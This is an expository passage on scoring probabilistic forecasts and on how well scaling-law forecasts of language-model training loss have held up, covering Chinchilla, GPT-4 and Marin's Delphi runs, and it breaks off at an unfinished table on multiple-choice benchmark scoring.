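Many forecasts give a range or a probability instead of a single number. The simplest check on ranges is interval coverage, the share of intervals that contain the result. About nine in ten of a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain it. Checking this requires many forecasts. With ten independent forecasts, even a forecaster whose intervals are exactly right will have eight or fewer that contain the result about one time in four.

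A scorer can learn more from the same forecasts by recording the percentile at which each result fell in its forecast distribution. *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) describes this check, called a PIT histogram, for weather forecasts. The percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster near 0 and 100, the forecaster was overconfident.

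Coverage has an obvious loophole, since anyone can catch every result with an interval wide enough. Scoring rules close it by giving one number for both accuracy and confidence. For an event that either happens ($y = 1$) or doesn't ($y = 0$), the Brier score is

$$(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is $-\ln$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually occurred. For the same forecast it is 0.11 or 2.30.

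Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives a worse score of 0.30. If the scorer used the plain difference $|p - y|$ instead, stating 70% would give 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

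Two proper scoring rules can still rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose nine of ten predicted events happen, and one forecaster gave each event a 99% chance while another gave each 80%. The 99% forecaster has a slightly better Brier score, 0.098 against 0.100 (lower is better for both rules). The 80% forecaster has a better logarithmic score, 0.36 against 0.47, because that rule heavily penalises a confident miss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that such differences can persist even with unlimited data, as long as neither forecaster is perfect. They advise choosing the rule that suits the purpose. A safety team that would rely on a "99% sure" forecast has reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

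For a quantity such as loss, the forecaster can give a whole distribution. The logarithmic score then uses the probability density at the measured value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses all of the distribution:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a probability forecast with the result $y$. At each threshold $x$, it takes $F(x)$, the forecast probability that the result will be $x$ or less, and subtracts 1 if $y$ was $x$ or less, or 0 otherwise. The square of this difference is a Brier score, and the CRPS is the integral of these scores over all thresholds. It has the same units as the quantity being forecast, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

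The table applies these measures to three forecasters whose predictions were bell curves of different widths, all centered on a loss of 2.00. The measured loss was 2.02.

| Standard deviation of forecast | 90% interval | Contains 2.02? | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.992 to 2.008 | No | 3.62 | 0.017 |
| 0.02 | 1.967 to 2.033 | Yes | −2.49 | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 1.836 to 2.164 | Yes | −1.36 | 0.025 |

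Lower scores are better, and the middle forecaster has the lowest score on both the CRPS and the logarithmic score. Coverage can't distinguish that forecaster from the vague one. The vague forecaster has the worst CRPS, and the overconfident one has the worst logarithmic score.

The logarithmic score has no upper limit, so a single result that a forecaster gave zero probability makes the average infinite. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), the organisers of an American influenza forecasting challenge capped the penalty to avoid this, but the capped rule is no longer proper. The CRPS stays finite in such cases.

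The CRPS, however, depends on the scale. Some researchers report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that changing the scale this way never affects which forecast gets the better logarithmic score, but may affect which one gets the better CRPS. When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts of COVID-19 in Europe on a logarithmic scale, the ranking of the models changed.

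Scorers can use the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS, when forecasters publish only a few percentiles, as in many surveys. If forecasters publish a single number, the scorer should find out whether it is a mean or a median. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that squared error suits a forecast of the mean and absolute error suits a forecast of the median. The mean and median can be years apart for an arrival date with a long tail of late possibilities.

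### Baselines and skill scores

An error of 4% may be impressive or trivial, depending on how hard the quantity was to predict. A skill score compares it with the error of a simple baseline forecast:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A skill of 0 means the forecaster did as well as the baseline, and a negative skill means the baseline was better. Skill can be calculated with any of the error measures above, including the CRPS.

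The easiest baseline to beat is no change, which predicts that the next model will equal the best one so far. Choshen and colleagues used baselines of this kind. Their fitted laws had a typical best error of 4%, compared with 18% for the baselines, which gives a skill of roughly 0.8. That is good evidence that the laws captured some improvement with scale, although hardly anyone expected the larger models to be no better.

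A straight line through recent results is usually a harder baseline to beat than assuming no change. The four made-up models from the first section scored 25%, 30%, 62% and 89%. Suppose a forecaster saw the first three scores and predicted 80% for the fourth, an error of 9 points. The no-change baseline predicts 62%, which is 27 points off, so the forecaster's skill is 0.67. But a line through the 30% and the 62% predicts 94%, which is only 5 points off, and against that baseline the skill is −0.8. Reporting only the 0.67 would hide the fact that the forecast was less accurate than the straight line.

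The per-task average is an important baseline when a forecast covers many tasks. It predicts that a new model will match earlier models' average score on each task. Suppose earlier models averaged 80% on one task and 20% on another, and the new model scores 84% and 24%. A forecast of 85% and 15% is off by 5 points on average, compared with 30 points for a guess of 50% on both tasks and 4 points for the per-task average. The forecast beat the 50% guess mostly because the forecaster knew which task was easier, which doesn't require a scaling law.

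Whether a scaling law based on compute forecasts better than a trend over time depends on how steadily compute grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) made a similar comparison using costs for 51 products and technologies. One method predicted cost from cumulative production, and the other extended the cost trend over time. The two performed about equally well, even though the researchers gave the first method the true future production figures. Production had grown at a nearly constant rate in most cases, and the two methods give the same forecast when that rate is constant.

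The same reasoning applies to training compute. If compute grows fivefold every year, a scaling law has little chance of predicting the yearly frontier better than a trend line does, so a tie is not evidence against the law. Models trained with unusually high or low compute for their date provide a more informative comparison. The law can also help predict what would happen if developers changed how much compute they used, which the trend line can't do.

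### Fit and extrapolation

A curve that passes close to the small models may still miss the large one. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argue that researchers should therefore judge a law by its extrapolation loss, the error on points beyond the range of the fit. They measure it as

$$\sqrt{\text{average of } (\log \hat\varepsilon - \log \varepsilon)^2}$$

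where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the predicted error or loss of a model and $\varepsilon$ the measured one. Because of the logarithms, predicting 0.1 for a result of 0.099 counts the same as predicting 1.0 for a result of 0.99.

The main example is an image classifier. The researchers recorded its error rate as it trained on up to 500 million pictures, and fitted power laws with exponents between −0.24 and −0.40. The curves nearly coincided over the fitted data, and the one with an exponent of −0.24 fitted best. But the −0.40 curve best predicted the results at one to two billion pictures. The best-fitting curve had greatly underestimated the benefit of additional data.

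The choice of formula can matter as much. In a test on machine translation, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted several formulas to models trained on up to 256 million pairs of sentences and predicted the result for 512 million. For one architecture, a power law with no irreducible loss had an extrapolation loss of 0.26. Adding an irreducible loss cut this to 0.039, and their own, more flexible formula cut it to 0.010. On language modelling, the formula with an irreducible loss and the more flexible one did about equally well.

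These tests support judging scaling laws by extrapolation, but they don't go far beyond the fitted data. The largest held-out value was usually only twice the largest fitted one, while OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated by a factor of thousands. An extrapolation loss is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how far beyond the fitted data it was measured.

An analyst who picks −0.40 because it matched the held-out results can no longer use those results to test it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, avoided this problem by dividing their models into three groups. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, compared methods on models with 67 to 134 million, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final test. Forcing the exponents for size and data to be equal slightly improved the prediction in the final test but worsened it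 in the middle group, so an analyst with only one of those groups would have judged the change wrongly or too confidently.

### How errors grow with distance

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived how fast forecast errors should grow with time and tested the result on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. For each year in each series, they forecast later costs by extending the average of the previous five yearly changes, using no later data. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead, to compare with actual costs.

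They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year brings the usual improvement plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent. If $K$ is the typical size of a shock, the expected squared error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term $\tau$ comes from new shocks that nobody could have foreseen. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from having misjudged the trend, and it dominates at long range because a wrong slope does more damage every year. The square root of this expression gives the typical error, here in units of $K$:

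| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The historical errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large as predicted because one year of unusually fast progress tended to follow another. Adding that tendency to the model made it match the data. Beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast, though there are few data at that range. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable.

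Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole period. A forecaster midway through could not have known which ones to drop, so leaving them out may make trends look more dependable than they were. However, they report that their basic results did not depend on which technologies they included.

The formula describes costs, so its constants shouldn't be expected to hold for AI, but its structure still helps in comparing forecasts. A forecaster who was 10 points off at five years may have done better than one who was 5 points off at one year, since the expected error in the table is nearly three times as large at five years. Many AI benchmarks have only a few years of results, so uncertainty about the trend will be a large part of any long-range forecast.

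For a scaling law, the distance of a forecast is measured in compute, and the effect of a wrong exponent grows with the logarithm of that distance. The formula that Lafond and colleagues derived for forecasts based on production suggests that the exponent can be estimated more precisely when the past data cover a wider range of inputs. A scaling ladder that spans four factors of ten in compute should therefore give a more precise exponent than one with the same number of models that spans two.

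### Why twenty scores are not twenty tests

A laboratory may release one model with twenty benchmark scores. If a forecaster predicted all twenty and most came out close, those are not independent successes, because the scores come from the same training run. If the developer used twice the expected compute, or found a better training recipe, nearly all the scores will be higher than predicted.

Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. Suppose the $n$ forecast errors all vary equally and each pair has a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is then $1+(n-1)r$ times as large as it would be for independent errors, so the set is worth

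$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent results. With $n = 20$ and $r = 0.5$, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. More benchmarks hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2 in this case. With $r = 0.2$, the twenty scores would be worth about four.

In the formula, $r$ is the correlation between the forecast errors, and the correlation between the scores themselves can be a poor guide to it. A scorer needs several models to estimate $r$, by checking whether a model that beats its forecast on one benchmark tends to beat it on the others. With only one model, $r$ can't be estimated, so a cautious scorer would count the whole release as one or two results. The twenty scores can still help show whether the forecaster did relatively better on coding than on mathematics, because a shared error cancels out of that comparison.

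The same problem arises when forecasts overlap in time, as they did in Farmer and Lafond's backtests. A forecast from 1990 to 2000 and one from 1991 to 2001, for example, share nine years of events. Technologies with long records also supplied far more forecasts than those with short ones. To allow for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated many data sets with the same structure and measured how much the average error varied among them. They also found that giving every technology equal weight made little difference. Someone scoring AI forecasts could likewise give each model equal weight, however many benchmarks its developer reported.

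### Errors of level, slope and shape

Results from several later models can show what kind of error a forecaster made. If the level is wrong, the reducible loss is off by the same factor everywhere, so the shortfall in compute stays constant. If the slope is wrong, the exponent is off and the shortfall grows steadily. If there is a break, the law held only up to some point. The table shows all three errors for the law $L = 1.7 + 0.3\,(C/C_0)^{-0.15}$, with the shortfall in compute in brackets. In the break example, the exponent halves beyond $100\,C_0$.

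| Compute | Predicted loss | Level: reducible loss 6.7% higher | Slope: exponent 0.13 | Break after $100\,C_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_0$ | 2.000 | 2.020 (1.5×) | 2.000 (none) | 2.000 (none) |
| $10\,C_0$ | 1.912 | 1.927 (1.5×) | 1.922 (1.4×) | 1.912 (none) |
| $100\,C_0$ | 1.850 | 1.860 (1.5×) | 1.865 (1.8×) | 1.850 (none) |
| $1000\,C_0$ | 1.806 | 1.814 (1.5×) | 1.822 (2.5×) | 1.827 (3.2×) |

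Someone who had only the model at $1000\,C_0$ could not tell the three cases apart, because the loss would be at most about 1% too high in each. At $10{,}000\,C_0$, the shortfall would still be 1.5-fold with the error of level, but 3.4-fold with the error of slope and 10-fold after the break. To distinguish them, a scorer needs results at several levels of compute and should plot the errors against compute. Zhao and Ren recommend the same check before anyone commits a larger budget, since a trend in the errors reveals a changing slope or irreducible loss.

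Random variation alone can produce a slope error like the one in the table. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of machine translation, simulated random variation of 2% in the measured losses. The fitted exponent then varied with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as the difference between 0.15 and 0.13. Such an error doesn't show that the power law is the wrong formula, because a forecaster who fitted the right formula to noisy losses from small models would often make it.

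Modest errors in slope or shape do the most harm when someone uses two curves to choose between two recipes. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) fitted power laws to two training methods to find the compute at which one would overtake the other. One method's results diverged from its predicted curve before a tenfold extrapolation, and the other's before a thirtyfold one. The fitted curves crossed between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops (an exaflop is $10^{18}$ operations here), but the actual crossover came between 200 and 300. Both curves captured the general trend, but the predicted crossover was too high by a factor of at least 13.

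## Have forecasts of training loss held up?

Forecasts of loss have mostly held up when forecasters extended a curve to a larger model trained by the same recipe. The worst failure was the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data that came with the first scaling law.

Few forecasts of training loss have been tested. Loss depends on the text it is measured on and how that text is split into tokens, so one laboratory's formula cannot be checked against another's published loss. A proper test requires developers to forecast the loss of their own next model and then report both the forecast and the actual loss.

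### The first law and its correction, 2020 to 2022

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their laws in 2020 to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When model size was well chosen for the compute available, $C$, loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.050}$. When only the amount of training text, $D$, limited a model, loss fell in proportion to $D^{-0.095}$. They recommended spending most extra compute on model size. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

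Kaplan and colleagues warned that these trends must eventually conflict. Under their recommended split, the amount of training text grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.27}$, so the lowest loss possible under the data law falls only as $C^{-0.026}$. Under the compute law, loss falls about twice as fast, so the predicted loss eventually drops below that minimum. They estimated that this would happen at very roughly $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

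GPT-3 came a few months later, trained with about a third of that compute, and was the first test of the compute law on a much larger model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that loss had followed the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

The advice on how to split compute between model size and text did not hold up. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. In one, which used IsoFLOP curves, they fixed a compute budget, trained models of different sizes on as much text as the budget allowed, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. They repeated this for nine budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. All three methods found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each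 should be roughly three times as large.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, whereas Gopher had 280 billion. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same budget, which was nearly 200 times the largest IsoFLOP budget, and it beat Gopher. The team published the forecast and the result together, so the forecast was not preregistered. The test also compared only two sizes, so it can't show whether a model with 40 billion parameters would have been better than Chinchilla.

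The conflict that Kaplan and colleagues found now seems to have come from splitting compute wrongly between model size and training text. If the text grows as $C^{0.5}$, their data law allows loss to fall as $C^{-0.048}$, almost as fast as their compute law predicts.

A bad split of compute between model size and training text could go unnoticed for two years because it barely raises the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula puts Gopher's loss only 3% above Chinchilla's. GPT-3 did fall on the predicted curve, but checking this could not reveal that a better curve existed, because every model the curve described was too large for its training text.

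The 2020 finding that loss falls smoothly with scale has held up, and the trend is close enough to a power law that the loss of large models can be predicted from small ones. The recommended split of compute between model size and training data did not hold up. The compute law would also fail if extended far enough, because it has no term for irreducible loss.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models and measured the loss partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

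Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and traced its disagreement with Chinchilla to three other causes. The 2020 method left the model's final layer out of the compute count. Its warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises, was too long for small models. It also failed to adjust the optimiser's settings to the size of the model. The researchers corrected these problems one at a time, and once they had corrected all three, their results agreed with Chinchilla's. The factor that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed turned out to matter little.

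In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute much of the gap to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's count excluded the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A small model with six layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 19 million parameters in its layers and 26 million in the table. In GPT-3, the table is less than 1% of the model. Excluding it therefore reduces the count proportionally far more for small models than for large ones, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study using only small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

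These errors came from the experiments and the bookkeeping, and more data points of the same kind would not have exposed them. Results from a series of increasingly large small-scale models can fit a curve closely and still have a bias that grows with scale.

The Chinchilla formula also needed correction. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data points from the original paper's graphs and refitted the formula's five constants. The published constants fitted the recovered data poorly, and the published confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) attributes the narrow intervals to an optimiser that stopped too early. It also cites a 2025 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that the recommended ratio of data to parameters is fairly robust to such problems.

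Loss forecasts are less robust than the ratio. The refit raised the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. For Chinchilla itself, the old constants give a loss of 1.94 and the new ones 1.97, a difference of 2%. For a model with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, with the increase split equally between model size and data, the old constants give 1.78 and the new ones 1.86. Loss therefore falls by 0.16 under the old formula and 0.11 under the new one, so someone using the published constants in 2022 would have expected nearly 50% more improvement than the refit predicts.

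### GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated further than any of these. OpenAI fitted a scaling law, with compute as its only variable and a term for irreducible loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast used no partial results from GPT-4's training run, and the measured loss was very close to the fitted curve.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate within a group, which changes more regularly with compute than the pass rate itself. The graph in the GPT-4 technical report shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate.

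Outsiders can check very little of this. They don't have the figure for GPT-4's compute, the fitted constants or the smaller models, so they can't repeat the fit or try a different formula on the same data. They also don't know whether the company made similar forecasts for other models and left them out. The result is still good evidence that an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude can work, although the company had an interest in reporting a success.

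### Marin's Delphi suite

The strongest public test so far comes from Marin, an open project that builds language models and releases their data and code. In 2026 it published Delphi, a suite of 88 training runs that follow one recipe. Eighty-one are small runs at seven compute budgets between about $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The team held out the other seven runs to test its forecasts: three with different random seeds at $10^{21}$ FLOP, three at $10^{22}$ and one at $10^{23}$.

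The small runs form IsoFLOP curves, so many of them deliberately use an unbalanced split between parameters and training tokens. The model described in Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* has 6.7 billion parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. The largest run used about 25 tokens per parameter, and Marin lists it at 25 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens. Measuring how much a bad split raises loss at small budgets helps researchers find the good split at large budgets.

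The recipe also addresses a problem that misled Kaplan and colleagues. A fixed rule sets the learning rate for every run, including a correction that lowers it as the amount of training text grows. For the largest run, this correction alone cuts the rate to about a fifth of its value at 2.5 billion tokens. If someone had tuned each small run by hand and then guessed the settings for the large one, an error in the forecast could have come from the guessed settings as easily as from the scaling law.

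The preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss, and Marin describes it as using 300 times less compute than that run. That factor is roughly the ratio between the largest run and the biggest single small run, but the small runs together used more compute. If the team spread the 81 small runs evenly over the seven compute budgets, about a dozen of them used $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP each, which already adds up to 4% of the large run's compute, well above one three-hundredth. A reliable forecast could still be worth 4% of the budget to a developer about to spend a hundred million dollars on training.

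Marin applied the same process to benchmark scores, which are harder to forecast than loss, including scores on the mathematics test GSM8K. It released the models and data behind its loss graphs, and other researchers soon used them to test rival methods.

### Other methods on the same runs

*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) gave several methods the 81 small runs and compared their predictions with the seven held-out results. The errors below are averages in nats, the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms.

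| Method | Average error on the seven held-out runs (nats) |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, correcting a Chinchilla fit | 0.0093 |
| Delphi team's own forecast | 0.0182 |
| XGBoost | 0.128 |
| Chinchilla formula fitted to the 81 runs | 0.149 |
| NCPL | 0.204 |

TabPFN is a general-purpose model for tables of numbers. Li and Liu gave it the small runs as rows of a table and had it predict how far each new run's loss would differ from the fitted Chinchilla formula. XGBoost combines many decision trees. NCPL is a language model that other researchers fine-tuned to predict a training run's loss from a description of the run. Li and Liu used the released version.

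TabPFN's average error was half the Delphi team's. It was off by 0.005 nats at $10^{21}$ FLOP, 0.006 at $10^{22}$ and 0.032 at $10^{23}$. Language models of this size typically have losses between 2 and 3, for which an error of 0.2% is 0.004 to 0.006 nats. If Marin's percentage refers to the same loss, the Delphi team's forecast was several times more accurate than TabPFN's on the largest run. That run matters most for long-range forecasting, but the average mostly reflects the other six, which are much closer to the fitted data.

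For losses between 2 and 3, an average error of 0.0182 nats is between 0.6% and 0.9%. A method with errors of that size will come within 0.2% on a given run between one time in seven and one time in five. Some of the well-known 0.2% accuracy at $10^{23}$ FLOP was therefore probably luck, and "within 1%" describes the method more fairly than "within 0.2%".

The timing also favours the team, which made its forecast for the largest run before the result existed, whereas Li and Liu scored the other methods afterwards. Li and Liu report that TabPFN's error rises to 0.053 nats without the Chinchilla formula as a starting point, so its lead depends on a design choice that is sensible but that nobody had to commit to in advance.

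The same paper shows how much a loss forecast depends on keeping the training recipe fixed. DataDecide is a collection of models trained on 25 different mixtures of data. TabPFN used the smaller models to predict the final losses of those with 750 million and 1 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.018 nats. When Li and Liu withheld the name of the mixture, the error rose to 0.112. The Chinchilla formula, which has no term for the mixture, had an error of 0.110. Among models of the same size, the choice of mixture accounted for 99% of the variation in loss. A scaling law fitted to earlier models therefore can't be expected to predict a later model's loss if the developer has since changed the data.

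### Two larger mixture-of-experts runs

Marin has since moved to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) announced that the team had preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. According to Backlist, the digest of social-media posts that carried the announcement in May 2026, the team beat the forecast.

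A loss lower than forecast is good news for the model's builders, but it is a forecasting error just as a higher loss would be. The forecast would have been excellent if the final loss had been 2.24 and poor if it had been 2.10. A digest of a post is also much weaker evidence than Delphi's released runs, so this second forecast adds only a little to the first.

The next model is larger, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. On 25 August 2026, Li and Liu froze a forecast of its loss based on four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large run's training. They scored it on the next 14 loss measurements, the last of which was taken 14.61% of the way through training. The forecast's average error was 0.022 nats, compared with 0.058 for Marin's official scaling law.

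The comparison is uneven because the official law used only the four smaller runs. When Li and Liu restricted TabPFN to those runs, its error was 0.079, worse than the official law's. They also settled the scoring rules after the first two measurements had arrived. Their 90% interval contained all 14 results, but these results are far from 14 independent tests because they lie on one smooth curve.

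Li and Liu predicted a final loss of 2.031, with a 90% interval from 1.850 to 2.455. The forecast remains untested because the run was marked as crashed in the public log on 24 September. The loss was already down to 2.2525 at the last scored measurement, with 85% of training still to go, so part of the interval covers final losses worse than one the model had already reached.

### Fits that agree on the data and disagree on the forecast

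Delphi's success seems hard to reconcile with *Ambiguous Fits*, in which Mlodozeniec and Frei show that many different curves can fit the same ladder about equally well but give different predictions beyond it. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect.

The ambiguity arises because the constants in a scaling law can compensate for each other. For small models, a law with a lower irreducible loss and a smaller exponent can give nearly the same losses as one with a higher irreducible loss and a larger exponent. The table compares two made-up laws, where $x$ is compute as a multiple of that used in the largest small run.

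| Compute ($x$) | $1.7 + 0.3\,x^{-0.15}$ | $1.6 + 0.4\,x^{-0.1245}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.546 | 2.545 |
| 0.01 | 2.299 | 2.310 |
| 0.1 | 2.124 | 2.133 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 300 | 1.828 | 1.797 |

Over a thousandfold range of compute, the two laws' predicted losses never differ by more than 0.5%, which random variation between runs could easily hide. At 300 times the compute of the largest small run, they differ by 1.7%. The laws disagree more about the compute needed to reach a given loss, because the second law reaches a loss of 1.828 at $x = 93$ rather than $x = 300$.

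The usual fitting procedure doesn't reveal this. The researcher picks a grid of starting values for the constants, runs an optimiser from each one until no nearby values fit better, and keeps the best result. This produces a single curve, but doesn't show how many other curves fit as well or whether a better one lies in a region the optimiser never reached.

Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the procedure to four real ladders: the data behind Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 ladder, a ladder of 149 runs from Apple, and Delphi's 81 small runs. For each, they fitted the five constants of the Chinchilla formula from 3,125 starting points, about as many as Hoffmann and colleagues had used. They then searched for other sets of constants with no larger fitting error and picked the two that gave the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. Depending on the ladder, the compute these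 two fits implied for the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The true ranges are at least this wide, because the search could have missed more extreme fits.

Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest fitting error possible in each box, and discards the boxes that can't contain the best fit. The remaining boxes give a guaranteed lower limit on the fitting error. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% larger than this limit. A better optimiser would leave fewer competing fits, and starting from more points did generally narrow the range.

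Perfect optimisation would not remove the ambiguity. In an artificial example with ten data points, two curves had fitting errors within 0.12% of each other, both guaranteed to be within 1% of the lowest possible error. At 300 times the fitted range, their compute estimates differed 75-fold. The researchers designed this example to be ambiguous, and they lacked the resources to run the search that provides this guarantee for the full range of forecasts on the real ladders. It is still unknown how much of the 14-fold to 146-fold spread would remain with perfect optimisation.

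### How Delphi could succeed anyway

The two results use different units, and far along a curve a huge difference in compute can correspond to a small difference in loss. Near the bottom row of the first made-up law, a 14-fold range of compute corresponds to a range of about 3% in loss, and a 146-fold range to about 5%. The extremes are also the worst cases that a deliberate search could find, and most fits lie between them.

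Even so, 0.2% is far smaller than 3%, so a curve picked at random from those that fit equally well would usually have missed by more than Marin did. *Meta Models* reports such a miss for the Chinchilla formula, which was fitted to the same 81 runs and was off by 0.149 nats on average, or 5% or more of any loss below 3. Delphi's forecast depended on the team's choice of formula and fitting method as well as on the small runs, because the data allowed many curves.

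The choices worked, but a single result can't show how much of that was skill. Suppose a sound method comes within 0.2% half the time, while picking a fit at random gives an error spread evenly between -3% and 3%, and so comes within 0.2% one time in fifteen. One forecast that close multiplies the odds in favour of the sound method by 7.5, so someone who had thought both explanations equally likely should now be 88% confident in the sound method. Such a large update from one training run is legitimate only because the team preregistered the forecast.

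The accurate Delphi forecast supports the method for this recipe, data and distance. The largest Delphi run used about 275 times the compute of the largest of the small runs, close to the 300-fold distance at which Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the ambiguity. Adding its result to those of the small runs would rule out many of the curves that had fitted the small runs alone. A forecast for a run with 300 times more compute again, about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, would depend on which of the remaining curves was used, and their predictions could again differ widely.

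## Why are benchmark scores harder to predict than loss?

The forecast of Delphi's loss was off by a fraction of a percent. Forecasts of benchmark scores are rarely that accurate, even when the training recipe stays the same. The curve that links loss to score is flat in some places and steep in others, and a score also depends on things that the loss doesn't measure.

### From compute to loss to score

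Most forecasters predict benchmark scores in two steps. They fit a scaling law and an S-curve to the same small models, then use the scaling law to predict a larger model's loss from its compute, and the S-curve to predict its score from that loss. Many use the loss on the benchmark's own questions instead of the loss on general text. *Item Response Scaling Laws* points out that the fitted constants then apply only to one benchmark and one family of models.

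Small models often score no better than chance, so very different S-curves can fit their scores. Under the made-up law from the first section, models with $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP would both score 25% on a four-choice test. S-curves with halfway points at losses of 1.95 and 1.80 both fit those results. For the model with $10^{24}$ FLOP, the first curve predicts 62% and the second 27%. Even a perfect forecast of that model's loss would not help the forecaster choose between them.

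In the middle of the S-curve, scores are hard to predict because the curve is steep. On the first curve, an error of 0.01 in loss changes the score by 4.7 points near the halfway point, 2.3 points for the model that scores 89%, and less than 0.1 points for a model at the floor. A forecaster who predicts loss equally well throughout can therefore look very accurate at the floor and very inaccurate a little further along.

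Two models with the same loss can have different benchmark scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models with identical pretraining loss performed substantially differently on other tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) attributes part of the noise in benchmark trends to differences in training data, architecture and evaluation.

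### What multiple-choice scoring adds

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced through the steps of the scoring:

1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could write next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss on the question.
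2. The scorer discards everything except the listed choices and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. The scorer takes the most probable choice as the model's answer and awards 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.

The table shows these steps for one made-up four-choice question and three models of increasing size. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors over all four choices, so lower is better.

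| Model | Probability of correct answer | Probabilities of wrong answers | Loss | Correct answer's share | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
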